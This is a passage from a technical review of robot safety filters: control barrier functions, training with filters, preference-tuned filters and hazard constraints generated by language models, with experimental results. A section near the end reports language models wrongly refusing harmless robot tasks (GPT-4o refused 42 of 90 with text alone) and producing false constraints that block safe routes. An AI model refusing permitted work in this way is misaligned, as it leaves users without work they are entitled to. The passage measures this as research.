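When Yun and colleagues added the filter to a drone policy only after training, the drone stayed safe but tracked the loop 41% to 45% worse than with a policy trained with the filter. When they trained with the filter and then removed it, no episode was safe.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, made the same comparison in a contest between two robots. They first extended the theorem to such games, showing that if both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its strategy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game.

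In experiments by Wu and colleagues, one four-legged robot tried to cross a line before time ran out, and another tried to stop it. A robot that fell, left the field or caused a collision lost at once. The researchers trained one policy with a learned filter switched on. They trained others with four common methods, then tested those policies with and without the same filter.

| Training method | Wins: no filter / filter added later | Safe games: no filter / filter added later |
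|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% / 46.0% | 69.7% / 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4% / 41.6% | 68.9% / 76.6% |
| CPO | 22.3% / 30.6% | 46.9% / 71.4% |
| Adjustable (Lagrangian) penalty | 63.0% / 49.5% | 67.6% / 75.7% |

The policy trained with the filter on won 77.5% of its games and stayed safe in 87.9%. Adding the filter after training lowered the win rate of three of the other four policies, in one case by 22 percentage points. According to Wu and colleagues, policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter keeps interrupting them. In a symmetric version of the game, where both robots race to score, adding the filter after training changed win rates by at most 7.4 points, but these policies still won far less often than the one trained with the filter, which won 76.5% of its games.

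On a physical robot playing against a person, the filter-trained policy succeeded in seven of ten rounds as attacker and seven of ten as defender, compared with five and six for the best unfiltered alternative. But the filter-trained robot broke a safety rule in three of its twenty rounds. Its filter is a neural approximation, and Wu and colleagues leave open what the theorem implies for imperfect filters.

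Learning can be slow even when the same filter is used in training and deployment. With α = 0.5, the cart's barrier filter cuts proposed speeds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s to 0.3 m/s. All three proposals then earn the same reward, so training gets no signal that 0.5 m/s was closest to the allowed speed. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the best achievable return is the same whether an engineer treats the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. In their experiments, aliasing harmed training more in the second design, where the training signal passes through the filter and loses the component that the filter cancels.

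A common remedy is to penalize the policy in proportion to how much the filter changes each action. This puts a safety term back into the reward. If the filter is perfect, however, the penalty does not change which behavior is best, because the policy can avoid it by proposing the action the filter would have substituted.

### CBF-RL: removing the filter after training

A filter needs accurate positions and some computing power for as long as the robot runs. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a control barrier function only in training, so that the finished policy can run alone. At every training step, their filter changes the proposed velocity v to

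v_safe = v + max(0, b − a·v) a / ‖a‖², with a = ∇h and b = −αh

Here a is the direction in which the clearance h grows fastest, and a·v is the rate at which h would change. The formula exactly solves the usual one-constraint quadratic program, so thousands of simulated robots can compute it in parallel.

The reward also gains a safety term:

r_safety = min(a·v − b, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1

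Both parts are zero when the proposal is acceptable. For the cart with 0.6 m of clearance, α = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, a proposal of 1.0 m/s earns −0.70 − 0.86 = −1.56, and a proposal of 0.4 m/s earns about −0.14. The filter reduces both to 0.3 m/s, but they still earn different rewards, which avoids the aliasing problem. In the main navigation test, Yang and colleagues multiplied this term by 100, while a step of progress toward the goal earned at most 20, so safety dominated the reward.

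In that test, a point robot moved among randomly placed obstacles. The table shows the share of 1,000 test environments in which the robot reached its goal.

| Used in training | Filter on at deployment | Filter off at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

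With the filter removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without one. The separation theorem allows for this because it concerns the policy and filter together. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action, so a policy that proposes one loses only the chance to propose something better. The policy can therefore be optimal with the filter on even if it steers straight at obstacles. Huang and colleagues saw a milder effect in π0.5, which began hitting obstacles again when they switched its filter off.

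Most of the safety that remained after the filter was removed came from the reward. Without the filter, the policy trained with both the filter and the reward avoided failure 92.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the policy trained with the reward alone, a difference small enough to be chance. Under random disturbances, the rates were 91.7% and 87.6%, so filtering during training did help there. But removing the filter from the policy trained with both still raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000.

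Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. For the stairs, h was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. With no runtime filter, the physical robot walked around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high without seeing them, using only its sense of its own joints and motion. A robot running a policy trained without the barrier caught its feet on these steps and stumbled. Yang and colleagues presented these results as demonstrations, without success rates.

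Once the filter is removed, the policy has no formal safety guarantee. Yang and colleagues prove that a filtered point robot simulated in small time steps can cross its barrier only by an amount that shrinks with the step size. The proof does not cover the humanoid's full dynamics or a policy running without the filter. As with SafeVLA, test results are therefore the only evidence that the finished policy is safe.

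A follow-up paper, *PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026), shows that a policy can also fail to learn what the filter does. A G1 had to dodge thrown balls using a camera on its head. In simulation, a policy trained without any barrier dodged 86% of repeated throws, and adding a simple penalty for letting the ball approach any body part raised this to 89%. A policy trained with a stronger barrier on the joint motions dodged only 76%. Keeping that barrier as a runtime filter gave 90%, but this filter received the ball's exact position from the simulator.

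Yang, Li and Ames suggest that the policy could not see the ball well enough to learn the stronger barrier. With exact ball positions as input, the policy trained on that barrier dodged 95% of throws even without the filter. They put the simpler version on the physical robot, where it dodged 19 of 20 throws with no filter. A policy trained this way therefore still needs good perception after the filter is removed.

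### FAITH: a learned filter for a humanoid

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the filter running and learns it from experience, because a humanoid with 29 joints is too complicated for a hand-built barrier. It trains a safety critic Q(s, a) to predict the greatest harm that will follow action a if the robot acts as safely as possible afterward. Harm is measured by how far any part of the robot enters a protected region, such as the space around a person. A value of zero or less means the robot stays out.

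A second network is the filter. Given the nominal action a, it outputs an action a_exec and learns to minimize

‖a_exec − a‖² + λ max(0, Q(s, a_exec) + δ)

The first term keeps corrections small. The second pushes the predicted harm below zero by a margin δ, and λ grows during training until this term dominates. The policy trains with the filter on and learns only from the task reward, which has no term for the protected region. If no safe action exists, for example after a hard shove, the filter chooses approximately the least harmful action. The separation theorem does not cover that case because it assumes the robot starts in the safe set.

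Zhang, Singh and colleagues apply the theorem to a perfect version of their filter. They state that the result does not guarantee that the deployed controller is safe, because its filter is only an approximation. They tested the controller on a simulated G1 over 4,096 episodes per task and compared it with an already trained walking policy that had a simple CBF filter added to its velocity commands.

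| Controller | Walking: safe episodes, return | Walking after a push: safe episodes, return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37%, 2,428 | 21.53%, 123.2 |
| Simple CBF, α = 0 | 99.95%, 2,094 | 84.52%, 115.5 |
| Simple CBF, α = 1 | 99.71%, 2,362 | 78.56%, 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95%, 2,365 | 85.45%, 80.0 |

In ordinary walking, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return with about two unsafe episodes. The simple filter with α = 1 also kept 97%, but had about twelve unsafe episodes. A filter added after training can therefore preserve most of the return when the task is easy and α is well chosen.

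After a push, FAITH reduced the return by about a third because the robot gave up its balance to fall away from the protected region. FAITH was safer than the simple filter with α = 0 by less than one percentage point, which may be chance. In the episodes where every method failed, the robot intruded 40% less deeply with FAITH than with no filter. Falling did not count as unsafe in these tests, and the harm measure did not include how hard the robot hit anything. A physical G1 also recovered from a light push and fell away from a stack of boxes after a strong one, but Zhang, Singh and colleagues report no safety statistics for it.

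### What filtering costs

*FAITH* measures how much reward is lost to filtering on a toy problem whose best safe controller is known. A point on a line can accelerate at up to 1 unit and must stay within 1 unit of the center, but it earns more reward the closer it gets to 2 units from the center. The best safe controller earns −219.37. A policy trained with an exact filter earned −219.40, close to the best safe return, as the theorem predicts. With FAITH's learned filter, the policy earned −220.64 and had no violations from any start where safety was possible. One simple CBF setting gave a higher return of −187.46, but the point left the permitted range in every episode. In this problem, staying within the range lowers the return much more than filtering does.

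Results worsened more when the policy was not trained with the filter on. In the toy problem, the return fell to −230.45 and safety to 97.5%. On a version of the Circle task, the return fell from 19.20 to 8.96. Zhang, Singh and colleagues also froze FAITH's filter and trained a new policy with it on. That policy achieved a return of 18.46 on the same version of the Circle task without a violation. One team can therefore build a filter that others use for several policies, as the theorem implies.

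Filtering need not reduce performance, but it usually will if the filter certifies too few states as safe or the policy has never trained with it. Both problems are hard to avoid with today's VLAs. None of these experiments involved training a VLA, and imitation learning provides no task reward to maximize with the filter on. The varied demonstrations that Huang and colleagues collected are the nearest substitute, but there is no theorem on how close they bring a robot to the best safe policy.

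A policy trained with the filter on is only partly separate from it. Developers can replace the policy and the robot will stay safe if the filter is valid, but if they replace the filter, they may have to retrain the policy to keep the robot useful.

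## Filters adjusted to what people prefer

Many filters can keep the same robot safe. The cart can creep toward a person at 0.3 m/s, or approach at 1.2 m/s and brake later, and the mathematics does not determine which behavior people would prefer near them. Engineers usually choose by trying parameter values until the robot's behavior looks right. Preference learning can make this search more systematic, while the filter still checks every command.

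### Tuning a quadruped's filter

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, were the first to tune a CBF filter from people's comparisons. A four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, had to walk between obstacles that it located with its cameras. Its filter chose the velocity v closest to the proposed one that met the condition

dh/dt − φ s² − a − b ‖v‖ ≥ −α h

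Here s measures how strongly the velocity command affects h. The terms with φ, a and b are safety margins added to the usual CBF condition. φ allows for differences between the commanded velocity and the velocity the legs deliver, while a and b allow for errors in the measured obstacle positions. The values of α, φ, a and b were chosen from a grid of 13,310 combinations using a person's feedback.

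In theory, large enough values of a and b cover the worst possible measurement error. When Cosner and colleagues estimated these values and used them in simulation, the robot was safe but never got past the obstacles. They wanted to give up some of this protection so the robot could make progress, and to let a person judge how much to give up.

The person watched the robot with three settings at a time, chose between them and labeled each one safe or unsafe. The software assumes that every setting has an unknown utility r and that similar settings have similar utilities. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting an estimated utility r̂ and an uncertainty σ. Comparisons update the estimates through the Bradley-Terry formula, and labels through a similar one:

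P(labeled unsafe) = sigmoid((β − r) / c)

The threshold β separates unsafe settings from safe ones, and c allows for mistakes in labeling. An unsafe label lowers the estimate for that setting and its neighbors on the grid, so the software can avoid some bad settings the robot has never tried.

To pick the next settings, the software draws random utility functions that fit the answers so far and takes the best setting under each. It considers only settings for which r̂ − 0.5σ is above β. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a setting it picks could have up to a 31% chance of being unsafe. Cosner and colleagues accept this risk because every setting with positive margins keeps some robustness, so a bad setting is undesirable rather than catastrophic. The risk is reasonable for a small robot walking at up to 0.3 m/s among obstacles, but less so for an arm working near someone's face.

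Learning took 30 rounds in simulation, where the measured obstacle positions were 10 cm off. It continued for seven rounds in a laboratory and three on grass outdoors, until the person was satisfied. With the preferred setting, the robot passed between the obstacles each time. Cosner and colleagues report "only minor safety violations" in simulation. They present paths and videos but no success rates.

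The margins added by the person's choices reduce the cart's speed cap from αh to (αh − φ − a) / (1 + b), so the cart stops where αh = φ + a.

| Setting (α, φ, a, b) | Cart's speed cap at 0.6 m clearance | Clearance at which the cart halts |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case estimate (2, 0.5, 0.065, 0.485) | 0.43 m/s | 0.28 m |
| Preferred in simulation (3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.015) | 0.69 m/s | 0.37 m |
| Preferred in the laboratory (4, 0.6, 0.4, 0) | 1.40 m/s | 0.25 m |
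| Preferred outdoors (5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.02) | 2.45 m/s | 0.10 m |

The outdoor setting would be dangerous on the cart, which can stop within 0.6 m only when moving at 1.55 m/s or less. The setting suited the quadruped because a separate limit kept it at walking pace. The person's approval is evidence about that robot at that speed, so an engineer could not copy the numbers to a faster machine.

The tuning also weakened the guarantee. The worst-case estimate of b was 0.485, but the search allowed at most 0.05, so no setting on the grid had the protection against measurement error that the theorem requires. Lowering φ also allows deeper intrusions. If the legs miss the commanded velocity by up to δ, h can fall to −δ²/(4αφ), which is 3.6 times as deep with the outdoor setting as with the simulation setting. *POLAR* (2022), which presents a toolbox for preference learning in robotics, describes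 the experiment as "still preserving safety guarantees". Cosner and colleagues more accurately write that they relaxed the requirements of a provably safe controller.

### A filter that assists a driver

With an exact barrier, people can adjust how a filter intervenes without weakening its guarantee. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) built a filter on this principle for people driving in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. The driver replaces the policy, so the nominal action is the driver's steering and pedal inputs.

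The filter uses the reachability value V(x), the smallest margin the car will ever have if it drives as safely as possible from state x. The current margin g(x) is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller. A related function, Q, also takes the driver's next action u into account:

Q(x, u) = min { g(x), V(f(x, u)) }

where f(x, u) is the next state. Like FAITH's critic, Q assumes that the car drives as safely as possible after action u, so V(x) is the highest value of Q(x, u) over all actions.

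In discrete time, the CBF condition limits how far V may fall in one step:

V(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − α) V(x)

Inside the safe set, g(x) is at least V(x), so it is also at least (1 − α) V(x). The smaller of g(x) and V(f(x, u)) therefore reaches this threshold exactly when V(f(x, u)) does, and the condition becomes

Q(x, u) ≥ (1 − α) V(x)

An ordinary CBF filter needs equations of motion to predict the next state for each candidate action. This version needs only Q, which a neural network can learn from experience, as in ShieldVLA. Training took Oh and colleagues more than three weeks, on 12.8 million steps that deliberately included many near-accidents. If Q is exact, at least one action always passes the filter, because the safest action has Q equal to V and so meets the condition.

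Suppose V is 2 m and the driver brakes too late, so that Q for the driver's action is 1 m. With α = 0.3, the value in the user study, Q must be at least 1.4 m, and the gradual filter adds just enough braking or steering to reach that. A last-moment filter does nothing until V reaches zero, then replaces the driver's action entirely with the fallback's. The gradual filter acts earlier, but at 30 steps per second it still allows V to fall from 2 m to about 6 cm in a third of a second.

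The software first searched all possible actions for the permitted one closest to the driver's, but errors in the learned Q made the safety results unsatisfactory. As a compromise, it now tries 2,000 blends of the driver's action and the fallback's, and uses the permitted blend closest to the driver's action.

In the user study, 83 people drove for ten minutes around a simulated Silverstone circuit with one opponent. The gradual filter assisted 29 of them, a last-moment filter assisted another 29, and 25 drove unassisted. Both filters used the same network. Oh and colleagues told everyone only that they might receive assistance. Each person also drove unassisted for five minutes before and after.

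Drivers with the gradual filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer failures than drivers with the last-moment filter, but that difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in collisions alone. The gradual filter intervened more often than the last-moment filter (30.3% of driving time compared with 19.7%), but its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 compared with 0.305).

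On five-point questionnaires, drivers with the gradual filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-moment filter, and they were more satisfied than either other group. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not compromise agency compared with driving unassisted. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average rating for control, though it was not significantly higher than the gradual group's. With groups of 29 and 25 people, a test would miss a moderate difference more than half the time. The study therefore gives good evidence that gradual corrections feel better than abrupt ones, but only weak evidence that drivers lose no sense of control.

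In the final, unassisted session, both groups that had used a filter drove slightly slower laps than the group that never had one. The difference was not significant, but Oh and colleagues see it as a possible sign of over-reliance.

The filter reflects people's wishes mainly by following the driver's own input as closely as it can. Oh and colleagues chose an α of 0.3 by trying the filter themselves. When they replaced the human driver with a driving program and tested ten values, 0.3 again gave the best balance. Lower values made the ride smoother but changed the driver's input more. If Q is exact, all these values keep the car in the same safe set, so a poor choice makes the car unpleasant to drive but not unsafe.

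The desire to allow racing did affect safety. A filter that assumed an opponent might swerve into the car at any moment would treat side-by-side driving as unsafe and forbid overtaking. Oh and colleagues therefore did not treat opponents as adversaries, and they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee there will be no collisions.

Some operators may not want a filter to change their commands. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) use a CBF filter to calculate a safe command for a drone, but the drone still follows the operator's command. The operator feels the difference between the two as a force on the control stick. After a flight, the operator replays it and turns the force up or down at chosen moments, and software adjusts the barrier's gains to match. In one recorded simulation session, this reduced the mean squared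 mismatch with the requested force by 23%. With a real drone, the operator asked for no force near one of three obstacles, and the adjusted gains suppressed it there. The system does not enforce safety, so this preference removed the drone's only protection from that obstacle.

### Constraints learned from corrections

In *Safety with Agency*, the engineers defined failure without the driver's input. But some limits are hard to write down, such as how far a robot may tilt a watering pot while carrying it. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) learn the constraint from people's corrections.

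Their robot uses model predictive control (MPC). At every step, it plans a short motion that minimizes the cost of the task without breaking a safety constraint, carries out the first action and plans again. The constraint has the form

z₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θᵣzᵣ ≤ 0

An engineer chooses the features z of the planned motion in advance, and the robot has to learn the r weights θ.

When the robot is heading toward danger, a person pushes it in the direction it should go or presses a key for that direction. The method uses only the direction of the correction, so pushing too hard does not distort the learning. Xie and colleagues assume that people correct the robot while it is still on the safe side of the boundary they have in mind. The second assumption is that corrections on average improve a combination of task cost and distance from this boundary, with the boundary mattering more as the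 robot gets closer to it.

Each correction then gives two linear inequalities that the right weights must satisfy. The software discards weights that violate them, fits the largest ellipsoid inside the remaining region and uses its center as the next guess. Every cut passes through this center, so it removes at least 1/r of the region's volume.

With two weights, each correction removes at least half the region. A region that starts as a square of area 64 is therefore smaller in area than a circle of radius 0.02 after at most 16 corrections. If the person would accept any weights inside such a circle, and correct feedback never discards them, the robot must have found acceptable weights by then. In 50 simulated runs of a swinging-pendulum problem this size, the method needed 11.8 corrections on average. A method that also used the strength of each correction needed 240.

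The convergence proof requires the initial region to contain the right weights. If it does not, the guesses move toward the region's outer boundary, and the software can report that its constraint cannot express what the person wants.

Fifteen people tested the method in two simulated games, guiding a drone through a gate and a robot arm through a slot. They succeeded in 89.3% of trials in each game, with about 16 corrections per successful trial. They also taught a real Franka arm to carry a watering pot past a sink and pour more than 50 grams of water into it on the way. They succeeded in 84% of 75 trials, with about seven corrections. The robot learned limits on the pot's position and tilt from the pushes, so nobody had to write an equation for spilling.

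Despite success in the drone game, the learned boundary matched only the top edge of the gate. All the targets were higher than the gate, so people mostly corrected the drone near that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone places a target below the gate.

### Choosing within the boundary or moving it

With an exact barrier, people who choose α are choosing among safe behaviors, whereas people who correct Xie and colleagues' robot decide what counts as safe. Cosner and colleagues' tuning falls between the two. It left h unchanged, but the lower margins made it easier for the robot to cross the edge of the safe set when its legs or cameras were inaccurate.

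When feedback moves the safety boundary, a mistaken signal can make the robot unsafe even if the filter's mathematics is correct. Suppose a person wants an arm to stay 0.6 m away. In a simplified version of the method, the software starts with a range of 0 to 1 m and an estimate of 0.5 m. The correct signal, "farther", would narrow the range to 0.5 to 1 m. If the person presses the wrong key, the software instead keeps 0 to 0.5 m, which permanently excludes 0.6 m, and lowers its estimate to 0.25 m. Later "farther" signals raise the estimate to 0.375 m and then 0.44 m, but it can never exceed 0.5 m.

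The controller then enforces the wrong distance as reliably as it would the right one. The check for an inadequate constraint gives no warning, because it tests whether the result is near either end of the original range, and 0.5 m is in the middle. Xie and colleagues report that wrong corrections were the main cause of failure in their user studies. In one failed drone trial, the person pressed "up" by mistake at the start and could not correct the drone's path afterward.

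Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, prove a similar result for policies trained on comparisons, where a single wrong label can exclude the right policy. They address this by keeping every candidate that agrees with a large enough share of the labels. In a simulated task with obstacles, they reversed 30% of the labels, and the robot still took the preferred route in 84% of runs, compared with 88% when all labels were correct. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) applies the same idea to rewards. For a safety constraint, more candidate boundaries would survive each round of feedback, and a robot that had to respect all of them would be more conservative.

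Users may also deliberately give feedback that isn't about safety. A user in a hurry may push the arm closer to a laptop because the detour takes too long. Xie and colleagues' method can account for this only to the extent that its task cost reflects what the user wants. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning constraints need to separate the task from safety in advance, whereas real preferences mix several unknown goals. In simulation, researchers can measure the effect of wrongly inferred constraints. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares policies trained on inferred constraints with one trained on the true safety costs, but this comparison isn't possible for a household robot, which has no true costs to use.

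An engineer can limit the harm from wrong feedback by combining the learned constraint with a fixed one, such as a minimum distance from people. As long as the robot always has an action that satisfies both constraints, a mistaken correction could make it spill water but could not bring it closer to anyone than the minimum. However, the fixed constraint covers only harms the engineer could specify, and people's corrections are most useful for the harms it leaves out.

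## A kitchen robot with constraints supplied by a language model

A filter that only prevents contact will let a robot arm carry a full cup over an open laptop, because its barrier depends only on distance. A 40 cm margin around every object would rule out a path 30 cm above the keyboard, but it would also stop the arm from picking anything up. The filter needs a limit that applies only to carrying liquids above electronics.

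Xie and colleagues had people teach a robot such limits by pushing it. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2025) get the limits from a language model and enforce them with a CBF filter. In a demonstration on a table with 17 objects, the filter let the arm carry a dry sponge over a laptop, but made it carry a cup of water around the laptop, slowly and with little rotation.

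### From an answer to a barrier

The system first builds a labeled 3D map from 50 to 200 depth-camera pictures of the scene. One network outlines the objects in each picture, and software merges the outlines into a cloud of 3D points for each object. CLIP, a network that matches images with words, then labels each object with the best match from a fixed list of indoor categories.

The software sends these names to GPT-4o, together with a description of the scene and the name of the object in the gripper. It asks about three kinds of condition:

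- Spatial relations: which of 12 relations to each object, such as above, under or around, would be unsafe.
- Behavior: whether the arm should approach each object with extra caution.
- Pose: whether the arm may rotate what it is holding.

For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation".

To turn "above" into a region, the software copies the laptop's points, moves the copies up beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed shape around both sets. This shape, a superquadric, forms a column over the laptop. The barrier is

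h = (|x/a_x|^(2/ε₂) + |y/a_y|^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + |z/a_z|^(2/ε₁) − 1

Here x, y and z give the gripper's position relative to the column's center, the a's are the column's half-widths, and the ε's determine how box-like it is. Suppose the column is 40 cm wide, both ε's are 0.5 and the gripper approaches straight from the side, so y and z are zero. Then h = (x/0.20)⁴ − 1, which is 4.06 at 30 cm from the center and zero at the column's edge.

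The CBF condition again limits how fast h may fall, but the limit is now a curved function α(h) instead of a constant times h. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues used h² for normal motion and h²/4 for cautious motion. With these functions, the gripper in the example can approach at up to 0.24 m/s from 30 cm away, or 0.06 m/s when moving cautiously. At 25 cm the limits are 0.05 and 0.01 m/s, and at the edge both are zero.

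The quadratic program combines all the answers:

minimize ‖u − u_cmd‖² + w · L_rot subject to dh_i/dt ≥ −α_i(h_i) for every barrier i

Here u contains the speeds of the arm's seven joints, and u_cmd contains the speeds the policy or human operator requested. The barriers include the semantic ones and the usual ones for avoiding collisions and staying within joint limits. L_rot measures how much the arm turns the held object, and w is zero when rotation doesn't matter. The program runs 45 times a second, using answers the language model has already given.

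The filter minimizes rotation rather than constraining it. Brunke and colleagues also wrote rotation as a hard limit, but softened it because the optimization problem might otherwise have no solution. The filter therefore forbids holding the cup above the laptop but only penalizes tipping the cup. With the rotation term active for the cup, the gripper's median rotation speed was 75% lower than with the sponge.

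### Trials on a table and in a kitchen

In the tabletop trials, a person steered a real arm holding various objects. Brunke and colleagues recorded 40 runs per method across eight combinations of scene and object. The table gives the average share of time the arm violated at least one constraint in four of those combinations.

| Scene and held object | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
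|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |
| Books, dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |

The semantic filter also had no violations in the other four combinations. But this count includes only the semantic constraints that the system itself generated. If GPT-4o had overlooked a hazard, the arm could have caused harm and still had a 0% violation rate. The result is good evidence that the quadratic program works, but it does not show whether the list of constraints was complete.

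The kitchen trials used diffusion policies, networks that produce a motion by gradually refining random noise. The five unsafe cases were a metal cup inside a microwave, a plastic box on a stove, a spray can on a stove, a bottle of water near an egg and a fork near a power strip. In five trials of each case, the semantic filter prevented the unsafe actions, while a collision filter allowed them.

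Brunke and colleagues report barrier values for these trials but not whether the robot completed its tasks. If the policy's task is to put the metal cup in the microwave, no alternative path makes the task safe. The filter can keep the cup outside, but the policy will keep commanding the robot to put it in, which is the deadlock described earlier.

In a user study, people steered the arm through a bottle-transport task to collect training data. They completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and violations fell from 5% of the time to zero. A filter can therefore also help people collect safer demonstrations for a policy that learns by imitation.

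### What the program guarantees and what the model guesses

As with AEGIS, the program's guarantee depends on an accurate map, a scene that stays still and joints that move as commanded. Even then, it doesn't ensure that the column over the laptop should be there, or that the language model has specified every column the scene needs.

Brunke and colleagues tested GPT-4o's answers against a set of more than 50 known constraints. When they asked for all the constraints at once, it found 78% of the real ones, but only 29% of those it stated were real. Asking a separate question about each object and relation raised these figures to 99% and 60%, so two in five of the constraints it stated were still false. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data, so accuracy may be somewhat lower in a new kitchen.

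A model can answer nearly every question correctly and still produce many false constraints. On the table with 17 objects, the held object has 16 neighbors and 12 possible relations to each, which makes 192 questions. If five of those relations are dangerous, a model that wrongly flags 2% of the other 187 adds about four false constraints.

If the language model fails to mark "above" as unsafe for the laptop, the filter lets the cup pass over the keyboard. If it wrongly marks "above" as unsafe for a cutting board, the arm has to go around the board needlessly and cannot put anything down on it. A developer can make one error less common by changing how readily the system accepts an "unsafe" answer, but the other then becomes more common.

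Brunke and colleagues ask the language model each spatial question several times and take the majority answer. If the model misses a hazard 10% of the time at random, a majority of three answers misses it 2.8% of the time. Voting does not help with a hazard that the model misjudges every time.

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, traced each failure of a similar system to its source. Their mobile robot uses a vision-language model to find places it should avoid, such as the area behind a line of traffic cones, and a CBF to keep out of them. Three of 60 simulated runs failed, two because the model missed a rule at a key moment and one because the software put an obstacle in the wrong place. No run failed because the CBF didn't enforce a correctly placed rule. A filter that only avoided collisions stopped none of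 the unsafe runs.

On a real four-legged robot, 26 of 30 runs succeeded. In one failure, the model produced an overly strict rule that blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system misidentified something or got its location wrong. Ravichandran and colleagues also derive a guarantee that the robot will complete 90% of its trips safely. The guarantee depends on the model's error rate, measured across 100 images, and assumes that the robot detects a hazard before entering it. The model takes about four seconds to answer, and in both failures in simulation it identified the hazard too late.

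In *From Words to Safety* (2025), people instead give a mobile robot its constraints in ordinary language. The robot doesn't have to infer what they consider dangerous, but its constraints cover only the hazards they remember to mention.

### Newer models and the option to refuse

In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) address the microwave problem by letting the model reject a task before the arm moves. If the model doesn't reject the task, it lists the hazards that a detour can avoid. It receives the camera image and answers by calling functions from a fixed set, such as "avoid above". The researchers also tested the models with an ordinary prompt. The table shows four of the seven models they compared.

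| Model | Hazards missed: prompt / functions | Tasks wrongly refused: prompt / functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% / 7.5% | 79.8% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% / 23.6% | 10.9% / 0.8% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% / 3.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% / 10.8% | 0% / 1.6% |

GPT-6 had the best combination of the two rates, but it still missed at least one hazard in 40. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed almost no hazards with an ordinary prompt, but it refused a tenth of the tasks it should have done. The functions greatly improved the results of GPT-4o, which Sosa Guzmán and colleagues used in their robot, but increased the share of missed hazards for four of the seven models.

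With the image and the functions, GPT-4o refused all 96 attempts at three dangerous tasks: putting a metal cup in a microwave, putting a fork on a toaster and pouring soap into a mug meant for drinking. It refused none of 183 tasks that the robot could do safely. With only the written instruction, it again refused every dangerous task, but it also refused 42 of 90 harmless ones. A test containing only dangerous requests would not have shown this difference.

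The detours sometimes prevented the arm from finishing its task. In one simulation, the arm had to carry a raw steak to a cutting board without dripping on other things. With collision avoidance alone, it always finished but always passed through the hazardous region. With the model's constraints, it finished 76% of the time, and 58% of all runs were both complete and free of violations. In a harmless version of the scene, the constraints reduced completion from 100% to 91%.

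### LIBERO-Safety

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, test physical and semantic safety separately. Their benchmark has 75 simulated tasks in five suites, each with three levels of difficulty. Four suites cover physical hazards:

- Grasping: holding an object by a suitable part, even when it lies at an unfamiliar angle.
- Human interaction: working with a simulated person who may shift position.
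- Tabletop avoidance: moving around fixed or moving clutter.
- Hand avoidance: moving around a human hand that is holding something.

The semantic suite contains unsafe instructions at three levels of difficulty. The easiest are explicit requests for damage, the middle ones violate physical common sense, and the danger in the hardest depends on subtle details of the scene.

Cui and colleagues trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations of the first two levels of the physical suites. An episode counts as a success only if the robot finishes without breaking a safety rule. The table shows success for four of the VLAs at the three levels, from easiest to hardest.

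| VLA | Grasping | Human interaction | Tabletop avoidance | Hand avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 79 / 59 / 35% | 85 / 89 / 83% | 58 / 63 / 57% | 55 / 59 / 51% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 65 / 51 / 19% | 75 / 85 / 73% | 55 / 49 / 53% | 51 / 55 / 50% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 50 / 79 / 1% | 68 / 80 / 69% | 65 / 41 / 40% | 61 / 51 / 43% |
| OpenVLA | 6 / 8 / 4% | 4 / 22 / 1% | 13 / 3 / 13% | 0 / 21 / 0% |

Most of π0.5's failures in the avoidance suites were not collisions. At the easiest tabletop level, it succeeded in 58% of episodes and collided in 2.7%. In other failed episodes, the arm hesitated until time ran out, moved into a position it could not get out of, or picked up the wrong object. A collision filter cannot correct any of these failures, and it can make hesitation worse, as earlier experiments showed.

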